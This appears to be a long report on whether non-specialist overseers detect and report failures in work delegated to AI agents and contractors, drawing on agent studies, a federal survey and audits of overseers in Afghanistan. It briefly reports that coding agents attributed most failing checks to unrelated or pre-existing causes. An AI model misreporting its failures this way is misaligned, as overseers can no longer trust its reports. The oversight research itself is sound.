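# How well non-specialist staff notice and report failures in work delegated to contractors and AI, and what training changes

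## How a failure in delegated work gets noticed and reported

Organisations often make people responsible for work they could not do themselves. For decades most of that work went to contractors, but some of it now goes to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Suppose a small firm has an agent handle its supplier payments. The agent writes a program that matches invoices to orders and produces a payment file every Friday, and the firm makes its office manager responsible for the result. She knows the suppliers and can read a payment list, but she has never programmed. One week the agent revises the program. The new version no longer deducts credit notes, so the firm starts overpaying three suppliers.

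Her position resembles that of a government employee who monitors a contractor building something the employee could not build. Both are overseers, who check delegated work and report problems with it, while the firm or the government stays responsible for the result. Both may also be non-specialists, which here means overseers without the technical knowledge to do or fully judge the work. Whether such people notice and report poor work and misconduct is an old question in contracting, as is whether training, certification or clearly assigned duties make a difference. Both questions are fairly new for AI, where a lot already depends on human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

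### Five steps from failure to correction

Before anyone corrects the overpayments, five things have to happen:

1. The failure leaves a trace that the overseer can see.
2. The overseer looks.
3. The overseer recognises what she sees as a failure.
4. The overseer reports it to someone with the power to act, a step also known as escalation.
5. That person acts.

The list adapts a scheme for human oversight of AI from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The scheme covers whether the relevant cues are available, whether overseers detect them and interpret them correctly, whether overseers are able to act, and whether a workable intervention exists. It includes passing a problem to another layer of oversight as one of several interventions. The list makes this a separate step because it is often the only intervention available to a non-specialist.

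Many failures leave no obvious trace. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) divides software defects into loud ones, where the code raises an error, and silent ones, where the code runs but returns a wrong answer. The credit-note fault is silent. The program finishes, the file arrives on Friday and the total looks ordinary, so only a deliberate comparison with the suppliers' statements would expose it. The office manager can't rely on the agent to warn them either. On the study's measure of how often coding agents anticipate later defects, eleven models averaged 18.5% for loud defects and 12.5% for silent ones.

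Even a visible sign of failure may come with a reassuring explanation. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software whose features change in stages. In that test, 367 stages ended with failing checks, and in 321 of them (87.5%) the agent attributed the failure in its message to something unrelated or already there. Some of those explanations may have been true, but someone who cannot follow the code has little means of telling which.

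Checking delegated work takes time, and overseers usually have other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that people grow complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. Contract overseers describe a similar problem. *Post-Award Contract Management*, from the IBM Center for the Business of Government, summarises a roundtable of contracting officer's representatives (CORs), the US officials who monitor contractors day to day. CORs often had this duty on top of another job, and tracking contractors' reports could overwhelm them and make it harder to see what was actually happening. One roundtable can't show how common these problems are.

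To recognise a failure, a person needs some idea of what the right result would have been. The office manager might have a supplier's credit note in her inbox, see the full payment on Friday's list, and still not realise that the credit should have been deducted.

If she does connect them, she still has to tell someone. She may not, because she doubts herself or assumes the matter is the accountant's responsibility. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation among the things an overseer needs to act. When they applied their scheme to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. Even if she reports the problem, she can't control how the director responds. The director may be busy, or may already have had several mistaken warnings that month.

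### What happens to 100 failures

The rates at each step multiply, so the share of failures that get reported is lower than the rate at any single step. In an invented example, 60 of 100 failures leave a trace that the overseer can see. She looks at half of those (30), recognises 40% of what she looks at (12), and reports 60% of what she recognises, so about 7 of the 100 failures reach someone who can act.

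| Invented scenario | Leave a trace | Looked at | Recognised | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 60 | 30 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Recognition doubled to 80% | 60 | 30 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Reporting raised to 90% | 60 | 30 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Both changes | 60 | 30 | 24 | 21.6 |

Doubling recognition doubles the number of failures reported, to about 14 in 100. Raising the share of recognised failures that are reported to 90% brings the number to about 11, and an overseer who reported all of them would pass on only 12. With both improvements, 78 of the 100 failures would still go unreported. Forty of those left no trace and 30 left a trace that nobody looked at, so greater willingness to report would not help with either group.

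The calculation changes one percentage and holds the others constant, but in practice they probably change together. Overseers may check work more often once they learn to recognise faults, and may stop checking if their reports get no response.

Real figures of this kind are scarce. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic skill in the programming language Python to complete short tasks with a coding agent, and planted silent defects in some of the agent's code. Of the 71 usable tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check in 65. In 40 they checked for a risk that followed from the task's requirements, in 35 their checking produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. They fixed 28 of the defects, two of them by a different route.

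The largest loss in that experiment came from participants checking something that could not reveal the fault. One planted fault made a billing program ignore refunds, much like the office manager's credit notes, and rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed it. "The overseer looks" therefore includes many checks that could never have found the problem. Because participants could repair the code themselves, the experiment provides no evidence about reporting. They could also all read some Python. An office manager who cannot might well fail to recognize a fault more often than they did, which was in five out of 35 cases.

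### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The chain above follows failures only. Overseers also look at sound work, and sometimes they report it.

The detection rate is the share of flawed deliverables that an overseer flags. An overseer who flags everything scores 100%, so this rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound deliverables that the overseer flags.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 deliverables come in and 20 of them (2%) are flawed. The overseer catches 70% of the flawed ones, which is 14, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound ones, which is 49. Her director therefore receives 63 reports, of which nearly four in five are wrong, even though most people would consider someone with those rates good at the job.

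The rarity of flaws causes this. If $p$ is the share of deliverables with flaws, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then the share of reports that are right is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Detecting every flaw would barely help, since only 20 of the overseer's 69 reports would be right. Cutting her false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, making about 14 of 24 reports right. If a fifth of the deliverables were flawed, 140 of her 180 reports would be right, even with her original detection and false alarm rates. How trustworthy she looks therefore depends heavily on how often the contractor or agent produces flawed work, which she doesn't control.

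Somebody has to check every mistaken report, and after enough of them that person may stop checking. The closest evidence is about machines. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found that false alarms from automated detectors damaged people's trust and performance more than misses did. But most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that compared easy misses with easy false alarms found similar effects on trust. It is a plausible guess that managers discount a colleague's reports in the same way.

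Two overseers can also be equally good at telling sound work from flawed but differ in how readily they flag problems. Signal detection theory, a body of methods from the study of perception, measures these two traits separately. Sensitivity is $d' = z(D) - z(F)$, where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The criterion is how much suspicion an overseer needs before flagging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, explains its measures with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%, which give a $d'$ of about 2.1. The invented overseer's rates of 70% and 5% give about 2.2. They discriminate about equally well, but an overseer with the 99% and 58% rates would file about 588 reports on the 1,000 deliverables to catch 20 flaws.

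A course that only makes people more suspicious will raise their detection rate, and a test that counts only the errors they catch will make the course look successful. *Beyond Accuracy* guards against this by also recording whether an overseer who rejected a flawed item named the requirement it violated, since a generally suspicious overseer will catch some errors by accident.

### Two kinds of missing knowledge

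The office manager may be a non-specialist in the subject, in this case programming, or in the AI system. If she doesn't know the AI system well, she may not realize that a passing test covers only what someone thought to test, or that asking the same agent to check its own work gives her no independent opinion. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Many people who supervise an agent at work may be neither.

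In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, knowledge of the subject seemed to matter. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This doesn't show that knowledge of AI is useless to an overseer, because the sample had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, all self-rated, and people can use agents often without knowing how they fail. But it is some evidence that people without subject knowledge won't become competent overseers just by working with agents for long enough.

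### The contracting officer's representative

US federal contracting has a formal version of the office manager's job. Only contracting officers may enter into and sign contracts for the government under Subpart 1.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. On many contracts, the contracting officer appoints a contracting officer's representative (COR) in writing to help monitor the technical work. The COR may not make any commitment or change that affects price, quality, quantity or delivery, and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts.

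The contracting officer's representative (COR) works between the contractor and the contracting officer, and sees the contractor's work up close. *Contracting Officer Representatives* (2005), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal agency that studies the civil service, lists the COR's usual tasks as reviewing progress reports, approving or rejecting technical deliverables, and making sure the contractor corrects defects. The contracting officer can change or end the contract but rarely has enough expertise in the field to manage its technical side, so a serious problem gets fixed only if the COR reports it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* relays four requirements for an effective overseer, including epistemic access (roughly, being able to know what is going on) and causal power (being able to change it). The contracting rules give epistemic access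 to the COR and causal power to the contracting officer.

A COR's position is comparable to the office manager's, but some CORs know much more about the work they oversee. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board describes CORs as the government's technical experts, which is clearly true of the engineers and scientists who oversee weapons contracts or nuclear clean-ups. But in 2005 the regulation gave no criteria for choosing CORs, and agencies were free to pick someone without the relevant expertise. The codified text now calls for certification, and for training and experience that match the duties. (Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*, Department of Defense contracting officers have used a revised version instead since 1 February 2026; the contents list in *FAR Overhaul* puts the COR at section 1.404.) When a COR lacks the expertise,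 the contracting officer can still ask specialists for advice. Otherwise, the contractor may be the only party who understands the work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is a further problem when a machine does or checks the work. It is the tendency to accept the machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it leads to two kinds of mistake.

An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the firm's payment system, which flags suspicious invoices, flags none this week, so the office manager doesn't open the list and misses an invoice that appears twice. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation. Suppose the agent recommends merging two supplier records as duplicates, and she approves even though her screen shows a different address for each.

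*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it, a strong claim that experiments on training can test. A non-specialist shows automation bias only when she could have checked the work herself, such as by checking the two addresses, but relied on the machine's output instead. If she approves code because she cannot read it, she has not neglected a check she could have made, and a reminder to stay alert will not teach her to read it.

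### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what anyone knows about overseers comes from surveys, audits, inquiries and experiments, and each is informative about different steps in the chain.

Surveys reach many people doing real work and can show which working conditions go together with better reported results. The Merit Systems Protection Board, for instance, asked CORs to rate the deliverables on their own contracts. But people can't report failures they missed. In the coding experiment, participants left the silent defect unresolved and gave a confidence rating in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. A survey of those participants would have recorded mostly successes. Surveys can even make training look harmful, because an overseer whose training helps her see more faults may rate her contracts lower than a colleague who misses them.

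Auditors can check the overseer's account for themselves. They can read the file that Subpart 1.6 requires every COR to keep, see whether anyone inspected the work, and compare the deliverable with the contract. Inquiries into a single incident are more detailed. Investigators can use emails and testimony to establish who knew what, whom they told, and where the warning stopped being passed on, so these inquiries are among the best sources on the reporting and acting steps. Hindsight can distort their findings, though, because a vague worry in an old email looks like a clear warning once everyone knows the outcome.

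Audits and inquiries also start from known failures, so they don't measure the share of failures that overseers detect. Twenty missed failures could be twenty out of 25 or twenty out of 2,000. Failures that an overseer caught early and settled with a phone call seldom prompt an investigation, and those that nobody found never do. An audit that drew deliverables at random and examined each from scratch would avoid this problem, but it would be expensive.

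In experiments with planted errors, researchers know the total number of faults, so they can calculate the share that people notice. If they also include sound work, they can measure false alarms. However, the rates depend on which faults they chose. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, a spread the researchers had not foreseen in their pilot. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a visible or silent fault, which is far more than most overseers would meet and may have taught participants to expect one. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had mattered. Participants also had no superior to persuade and no working relationship with a contractor to protect.

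## The US survey of 1,426 federal contract overseers

In early 2003 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board sent a questionnaire to people who oversee federal contracts. It reported the results in December 2005, noting that nobody had yet done an empirical study of how agencies manage these contracting officer's representatives (CORs). The questions covered the CORs' training, written duties, workload and accountability, as well as how their contracts had turned out, so the Board could see which working conditions went with better results. Nearly all the information came from the CORs themselves, which limits what the survey can show.

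### Finding the overseers

The Board had trouble finding CORs to survey because federal personnel records have no occupation code for them, as they do for contracting officers. Many agencies said they could list their CORs only by going through the paper file of every contract. The Board used whatever lists the agencies had, some of people assigned to contracts and others of people who had taken COR training.

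This produced 14,163 names from ten agencies that had spent about 90% of the government's contracting dollars in fiscal year 2000. The Board drew a random sample of 5,285 names and delivered questionnaires to 4,757 people, of whom 1,707 (36%) replied. After the Board excluded contracting officers and people with no contracting experience, 1,426 CORs remained. About two-thirds of them worked for the Department of Defense, although the Air Force did not take part.

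A list of people who have taken a course leaves out those who never took one, and people who cared little about the role were probably less likely to fill in a 40-minute questionnaire. So the survey may make agencies look better at preparing their CORs than they were.

Most respondents were in a very different position from the office manager who can't program. More than 80% worked in professional or technical occupations, and 53% held engineering posts. Over three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, and about 61% had been CORs for six years or more. When the Board asked how they came to do contract work, 70% gave their technical work or qualifications as a reason, while almost 80% said knowledge of contracting had played no part. If they lacked knowledge, they more often lacked it about contracts than about the subject. Some must have overseen work outside their own field, but the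 Board didn't report those respondents' answers separately.

### How the contracts turned out

The CORs rated the contracts they typically worked on by agreeing or disagreeing with a series of statements. The Board focused on four: that deliverables were of high quality, on time, complete when submitted, and fairly and reasonably priced. About three-quarters of CORs agreed with each of these, and about 52% agreed with all four.

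If the four ratings had been independent, only about 32% of CORs would have agreed with all of them ($0.75^4 \approx 0.32$). But CORs who thought the deliverables were on time also tended to think they were good, complete and fairly priced. The Board took this to mean that managing CORs well could improve all four outcomes at once. However, a COR with a generally good impression of a contractor might also give high ratings on all four without assessing each one carefully.

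The 52% is a share of the CORs surveyed, not a success rate for contracts. The other 48% didn't all report a failure, because they include anyone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to one of the statements. The Board had no independent count of failures, so the survey can't show how many of them CORs noticed.

CORs who worked only on fixed-price contracts did not report better results, although the Board had expected them to because these contracts are usually easier to oversee. The Board concluded that simplifying contracts was unlikely to help much, and looked instead at how agencies managed their CORs.

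### Written duties

Formal delegation is a written appointment that states what an overseer must, may and may not do. Federal rules already required contracting officers to give CORs one before the CORs did any work on a contract. But only about half of the CORs told the Board that they had always received one over the previous two years, and nearly a quarter said they never had. Since 80% said that their agency rated them on their contract work or otherwise held them accountable for it, some agencies were judging CORs on duties they had not formally delegated.

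CORs who always received a formal delegation reported better results. Depending on the outcome, 78% to 84% of them gave a favourable rating, compared with 64% to 69% of those who never received one. The gap averaged about 15 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with roughly 700 people in one group and 350 in the other.

Among CORs who always received a formal delegation, 44% said they frequently or always reported suspected conflicts of interest, fraud, waste or abuse, compared with 24% of those who never received one. The Board thought this was a powerful reason to delegate formally, apart from the legal requirement to do so.

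Those figures are hard to interpret because the Board listed reporting among 19 tasks that CORs do after a contract begins, and asked how often they did each. A COR who would report any suspicion but hasn't had one in two years could reasonably answer "never", "always" or "not applicable". The answers therefore depend on how much misconduct there was, how much of it the COR noticed, and how willing the COR was to report it. A letter that lists an overseer's duties could plausibly improve noticing and reporting, but CORs with formal delegations also tended to work on longer and more expensive contracts, which may have given them more to report.

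Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, and about 77% of CORs said that the contracting officer took action when necessary. Almost 90% said that contracting officers acted ethically. Fewer (77%) agreed that their own superiors did, while 17% were neutral and 6% disagreed. The Board suggested that doubts about superiors' ethics could discourage CORs from reporting problems, but it published no test of this.

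### Training, topic by topic

The CORs also said how much training they had received in ten contracting topics, their own technical field and five general skills. The Board then looked for links between the amount of training and the four outcomes. The table shows these links for the contracting topics and the technical field, along with the share of CORs who said they needed a moderate or large amount of further training.

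| Training topic | Outcomes that were better with more training | All CORs who needed more | CORs with 6+ years who needed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring contractor performance | Quality, completeness, cost, timeliness | 52% | 48% |
| Limits on acting for the government | Quality, completeness, cost | 53% | 50% |
| Contracting ethics | Quality, completeness, cost | 47% | 45% |
| Processing orders, invoices and changes | Quality, completeness, cost | 43% | 41% |
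| Close-out, termination and appeals | Quality, completeness, cost | 42% | 38% |
| Requesting and assessing bids | Quality, cost | 50% | 47% |
| Estimating prices and costs | Quality, cost | 51% | 47% |
| Developing requirements | Cost | 55% | 51% |
| Documentation | Cost | 37% | 35% |
| Contracting law and regulations | Quality | 57% | 53% |
| The COR's own technical field | Quality, cost | 63% | 61% |

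Training in monitoring contractor performance was linked to all four outcomes, and no other contracting topic was linked to timeliness. Monitoring includes assessing the quality of the work and deciding whether it falls within the contract, so it is the topic closest to an overseer's daily job. Training in law and regulations was linked only to quality, though more overseers wanted further training in it than in any other contracting topic.

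The table doesn't show that a course in monitoring does more good than a course in law, because the Board marked the links with ticks and gave no figures for their size. A topic without a tick may have narrowly missed the threshold. The Board also didn't assess how good any of the training was.

One of the general skills was linked to all four outcomes, but it's unclear which. The report calls it interpersonal skills but describes it as multitasking, setting priorities and keeping records, which is how the questionnaire described organisational skills.

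CORs most often wanted training in their own technical field (63%). This is surprising because so many of them were engineers, but the Board thought they might be struggling to keep up with changes in their fields. Barely half agreed that their agency made sure they got the training they needed.

CORs with less than six years' experience were more likely to want training than those with more. In monitoring contractors, 52% of all CORs wanted more training, compared with 48% of those who had been CORs for at least six years. The total includes these experienced CORs, who made up about 61% of respondents, so roughly 58% of the less experienced CORs must have wanted more training, a gap of about ten points. The same calculation gives a gap of about five points for training in the technical field.

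CORs preferred to learn from other people. On-the-job training ranked highest, with 65% calling it very or extremely useful, compared with 37% to 39% for classroom courses and seminars and 24% to 28% for self-paced and computer-based learning. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested what the CORs had learned, so they don't show whether any of the training helped CORs notice faulty work.

### Time, accountability and early involvement

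About 28% of CORs said they didn't have enough time for their contract work. Depending on the outcome, 67% to 71% of them rated their results favourably, compared with 79% to 84% of those who had enough time. But the share of working time that a COR spent on contracts was not linked to results. The Board concluded that agencies should ask CORs whether they have enough time, because the agencies couldn't tell from the number of hours.

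The Federal Acquisition Institute's *2014 Acquisition Workforce Competency Survey (AWCS) Report* covered 7,336 CORs and several thousand other contracting staff outside the Department of Defense. It found a strong relationship between how much time people spent on a skill and how highly they rated themselves at it. The response rate in the large agencies was only 15%, and nobody checked the self-ratings against actual work. Still, the contrast with the 2003 survey is a reason not to treat an overseer's confidence as evidence of good oversight.

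CORs whose agencies rated them on their contract work also reported better results in the Board's survey, particularly on timeliness, quality and cost. So did CORs who started before the government awarded the contract. About 78% of them said the deliverables were of high quality, compared with about 69% of those who started afterwards. One plausible reason is that an overseer who helped write the requirements has a clearer idea of what the contractor should deliver. Someone who takes over an AI agent that a colleague set up may not have that advantage.

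### What else could explain the links

The Board said it had no reason to think that CORs as a group would rate their contracts better or worse than they deserved. But a COR who misses faults will honestly give good ratings, so if training had only helped CORs spot faults, it should have led to worse reported results.

Instead, CORs with more training reported better results. They may have gotten better work from their contractors, by more than enough to mask any improvement in spotting faults. If not, something else must explain the link.

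The Board acknowledged that formal delegation might simply be a sign of an agency that manages its contracts well. CORs who always received a formal delegation also tended to join contracts earlier, carry out a wider range of tasks and have more training. Contract length could matter too, because CORs on longer contracts received formal delegations more often and also reported better quality, completeness and timeliness. The published comparisons don't hold these differences constant.

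Some of the CORs who never received a formal delegation may also have had only a small part in a contract and little say in how it turned out. The Board kept everyone on its lists who had contracting experience and wasn't a contracting officer, and respondents could answer that they had not yet officially become a COR.

Another problem is that the same person described both the working conditions and the results. CORs who thought well of their managers, contracting officers and colleagues reported better results, as did those who said their work location made the job easier. All of these conditions could improve results, but some of the pattern may arise because people who are generally content at work give more favourable answers.

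In some cases, a contract's results may have influenced the COR's survey answers. For instance, having too little time for oversight could cause a contract to fail, but a failing contract also takes up a lot of its overseer's time and could make the COR feel short of time.

This problem affects the link with formal delegation less than the others, because a person's mood shouldn't much change whether they report having received a letter. Better-run agencies could still account for the link, so the survey doesn't show that sending letters would close a 15-point gap. A letter costs very little, so an organisation could reasonably send one on fairly weak evidence, but it would need better evidence before relying on a letter in place of an overseer who understands the work.

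The Board asked CORs whether they had the technical expertise their contract work required and whether they held a relevant certificate. It also asked what they had done when a problem arose, with options including telling the contracting officer, rejecting the deliverable and going to the inspector general, and how well each action had worked. The answers could have helped show how non-specialists handle problems, but the 2005 report gives no results for any of these questions.

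### The Air Force study of 30 contracts

Researchers can use official records to avoid relying on what overseers say about themselves. Ortega (2018) did this in *Relationship Between Contracting Officer Representatives, Surveillance, and Contractor Performance*, a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School. He collected records on 30 fixed-price service contracts, ten from each of three Air Force bases. The services ranged from laundry and grounds maintenance to software maintenance and a teleradiology network.

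Ortega took the information on each COR from an Air Force tracking system. He recorded whether the COR had completed the required training, how many years they had done this kind of work, and how many inspection reports they had filed. He graded each contract's inspection plan from one to three. He counted a COR as having technical experience if their military job code closely matched the contracted service, as with an aircraft mechanic overseeing aircraft maintenance. Several CORs had no such match.

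He measured results using the government's database of contractor ratings, in which scores run from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (exceptional), and averaged each contractor's scores for quality, schedule and management. He then used a linear regression to estimate how each characteristic related to the average score, holding the other four constant.

| Characteristic | Result |
|---|---|
| COR's technical experience matched the service | 0.629 points higher (p = .014) |
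| Quality of the inspection plan | No clear link (p = .173) |
| Number of inspection reports | No clear link (p = .196) |
| COR's years of oversight experience | No clear link (p = .680) |
| COR had completed the required training | No clear link (p = .879) |

Contractors whose COR had matching technical experience scored about 0.63 points higher, nearly two-thirds of the gap between "very good" and "exceptional". If technical experience made no difference, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time. But Ortega tested five characteristics, and the chance that at least one would show a link this strong by luck is about 7%. The finding is suggestive, but a larger sample could easily overturn it.

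Only three of the 30 CORs had not completed the required training, so comparing them with the other 27 could miss even a large benefit from training. The study is therefore not evidence that training doesn't work.

The number of inspections is also hard to interpret. All of the contracts had monthly inspection schedules over one year, so each COR should have filed about 12 reports, but the actual numbers ranged from six to 32. Some CORs clearly weren't following the plan, but a high number could mean either a careful overseer or a contractor who needed watching. Years of experience were no more informative in individual cases. Of the three grounds maintenance contracts, the lowest-rated one had the most experienced COR, with 20 years.

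Using records also doesn't fully solve the problem of overseers missing faults, because CORs inspect the work and help prepare the ratings. A fault that the COR never notices is unlikely to lower the contractor's score. Contractors can comment on their ratings, and all 30 had agreed with theirs. Most scores in the sample were "very good" or "exceptional", and none were "unsatisfactory". Ortega doubted that the database was the best measure of performance, and cited Defense Department audits that had found ratings were poorly explained and an average of 73 days late.

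The link with technical experience has at least two possible explanations. Ortega suggests that a COR who understands the work can find problems and get them corrected before the rating is due. This fits the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. But CORs with matching experience may also have happened to oversee contractors who were already performing well. That could produce the same link, because contractors with good ratings in one period tended to have good ratings in the next, and the regression left out their earlier ratings.

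This study is much smaller than the survey, but it addresses non-specialists more directly because it compares overseers who had a background in the work with overseers who didn't. It doesn't show whether training can make up for not having that background. Finding out would require studying trained non-specialists, and auditors later found many such overseers on contracts in Afghanistan.

### Certification levels as a measure of skill

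A COR's certification level may be a misleading measure of skill to compare with contract results, although agencies already have it on record. Certification is an official record that someone has met the training or experience requirements for a role. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *2012 Acquisition Workforce Competency Survey (AWCS) Results Report* (2012) attributes the large number of CORs at Level 2 to a recent policy change, under which everyone certified before January 2012 counted as Level 2 unless their agency decided otherwise. For those CORs, the level mainly showed when they had qualified, so a comparison of Level 1 with Level 2 could easily confuse the effect of years in the job with the effect of a higher certificate.

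## Trained contract overseers without technical knowledge in Afghanistan

Most CORs in the 2003 survey had professional or technical jobs. In Afghanistan, many were service members who monitored construction, food, fuel or maintenance contracts on top of their main military job. They had usually taken a COR training course, but many knew little about the work they had to check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, described the results in *Operational Contract Support* (2012).

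### How service members became contract overseers

By October 2011 the Department of Defense had about 102,000 contractor staff in Afghanistan, almost as many as the 105,000 US troops there. The contractors ran dining halls, guarded bases, moved supplies and constructed buildings. The contracting officers responsible for this work were often somewhere else, so they needed people on site to check it.

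Central Command, the US military command for the region, had its own contracting organisation, which usually took its CORs from the unit that would use the goods or services. A unit that wanted a guard tower might therefore have to nominate an infantryman to oversee the firm building it. Units had to nominate a COR for any service contract worth more than $2,500 that needed regular technical monitoring, unless the contracting officer exempted it.

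The unit's commander was supposed to describe the relevant experience of each nominee for contracting officer's representative (COR) and confirm that they would have enough time. But Solis (2011), in *Operational Contract Support*, told a Senate subcommittee that nobody consistently considered technical expertise when appointing CORs. Some units had no one with construction skills to nominate. Army officials also said that many commanders, particularly in combat units, did not see contract oversight as a soldier's task.

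Before starting, a COR had to complete online courses and a locally run overview of the role. The contracting officer was then supposed to explain the specific contract, including its technical requirements, how to accept work and check invoices, and what to put in monthly reports. A soldier could leave this briefing knowing that a contract required welded steel stairs but not how to judge a weld.

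### How GAO studied the overseers

The auditors interviewed more than 150 commanders, contracting staff and CORs from over 30 military organisations in Bagram, Kabul, Kandahar and Camp Leatherneck. They also attended a week-long COR course in Colorado and completed the online courses.

GAO chose units that would be available during its visit, and military staff supplied the photographs of bad construction. So the study helps explain how oversight failed but can't show how often it did. Many of the explanations also came from contracting officials, who may have been inclined to blame the CORs for problems they shared responsibility for. GAO noted that the CORs weren't solely to blame.

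According to GAO, the Commission on Wartime Contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan reported in June 2009 that there were too few qualified contracting officer's representatives (CORs) in Afghanistan and that CORs there generally lacked training. In its final report in August 2011, the Commission concluded that poor government planning and oversight, along with poor work by contractors, had wasted resources and led to deaths. It also found that the military still needed more overseers with the right technical knowledge.

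### Gaps in the training

Defense officials told the auditors that the training might prepare CORs to monitor contractors in general but not necessarily for their particular assignments. It dealt mostly with low-risk contracts and didn't cover the difficulties of working with inexperienced Afghan firms at remote and dangerous sites. Some CORs had expected these firms to work much like American ones.

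CORs routinely had to write statements of work, which tell the contractor what to deliver, but the training also didn't teach them how. In one case, a contractor built a dining hall without a kitchen because the statement of work didn't include one. A COR who compared the finished building with that document would not have found the mistake.

Contracting officers were often too busy awarding contracts to brief CORs on their specific contract. One COR who never received this briefing was telling a contractor to do construction work and correct defects. He hadn't asked the contracting officer and didn't know that he might be exceeding his authority.

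Gaps in training affected reporting too. According to GAO, some CORs didn't realise they were responsible for making sure that contractors met the terms of the contract, so they didn't take problems to the contracting officer. A senior officer who worked on private security contracts described the same thing. Problems can go unreported even when noticing them takes no engineering knowledge. For instance, one unit was still waiting in February 2011 for some of the barriers it had ordered the previous May, well after the delivery date. Telling CORs what to report and to whom could plausibly help in such cases, although the auditors didn't test this.

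CORs on contracts run by the Defense Contract Management Agency had more support. The agency's full-time quality staff trained and mentored them, and they could consult specialists in food service, electrical engineering and fire safety. The auditors didn't publish a comparison of how many faults they and other CORs caught. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the agency didn't take on construction contracts. Its head in Afghanistan told Solis's team that it lacked the expertise.

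### The guard-tower staircases

At one forward operating base, a contractor built guard towers whose staircases had substandard welds and cracked joints. The stairs were unstable and too weak to climb. GAO reported that the staircase had to be torn down and replaced, while Solis had said that the towers themselves had to be.

The auditors concluded that the COR had missed the bad welding early on because he or she lacked the technical knowledge to see it and had no expert to ask. To catch it before the contractor finished the stairs and moved on, the COR would have needed to know that the safety of the stairs depended on the welds, what a poor weld looks like, and when to call in a qualified inspector, because some defects are hidden inside the joint.

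The auditors did not report who eventually noticed the fault, when they noticed it, or whether the COR had ever inspected the stairs. Their explanation depends on something like the COR having looked closely at the welds and thought they were fine. That may well be right, but the fault would also have got through if the COR had never visited the site, and the published facts don't rule that out.

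An expert may not have been needed to find the problem, since anyone who tried to climb the unstable staircase could have noticed it. In that case, an expert would mainly have helped by finding the fault earlier, when fixing it might have meant redoing a few welds instead of rebuilding the staircase.

Not every fault becomes obvious with use. If the office manager misses the overpayments, for example, the suppliers might never complain.

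In another case, a COR accepted cement block walls that a senior engineer inspector later told the auditors were poorly built. One wall had large holes where the scaffolding had been, which made it unstable. The holes were easy to see, but the COR apparently didn't recognise that they were a reason to reject the wall.

### Faults found after the buildings were finished

One contracting officer's representative (COR) was responsible for more than a dozen construction projects. Several contractors were pouring foundations or installing wiring and plumbing at different sites at almost the same time, and the COR could not be at all of them. Officials said that on projects like these, problems were sometimes found only after the building was complete.

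Much construction work is easiest to check before concrete and walls cover it. Even a trained electrician who arrives late may miss a wiring fault, and visiting on time doesn't help much if the overseer can't tell good wiring from bad.

A contractor also built a $2.4 million compound of five buildings outside the base's security walls instead of inside them, so nobody could use the buildings. Contracting officials blamed the number of contracts the COR was managing. This explanation is convincing because the mistake had nothing to do with technical quality. The COR could probably have caught it by visiting early in construction with the statement of work in hand.

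Elsewhere, a dining hall meant for 1,000 people went unused for a year because of electrical and plumbing faults, and repairs cost another $190,000. Officials blamed a shortage of overseers who knew about construction or could consult someone who did.

Officials said it was not uncommon for a COR to accept part of a contractor's work and learn later that it was substandard. Sometimes the next contractor found the faults. The Army's main base-support programme would not take over maintaining some Afghan-built facilities until its own contractors had repaired or replaced the wiring and plumbing. Those contractors understood the work, and the programme had good reason to check it carefully because it would be responsible for any later problems.

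CORs lacked time to oversee services as well as construction. One unit had a single COR for each of its dining halls, which were open 24 hours a day, so no COR could watch every shift. When units left Afghanistan at the end of their tours, their CORs left too, and contracts often went without an overseer for a while.

### The 2016 audit of 16 contracts

In February 2015 the US military headquarters in Afghanistan asked the Defense Department's inspector general to review how contracting officer's representatives (CORs) were doing. The headquarters was concerned that CORs had too little experience and training, and too many other duties. The results are in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Designation of Contracting Officer’s Representatives and Oversight Framework Could Be Improved* (2016).

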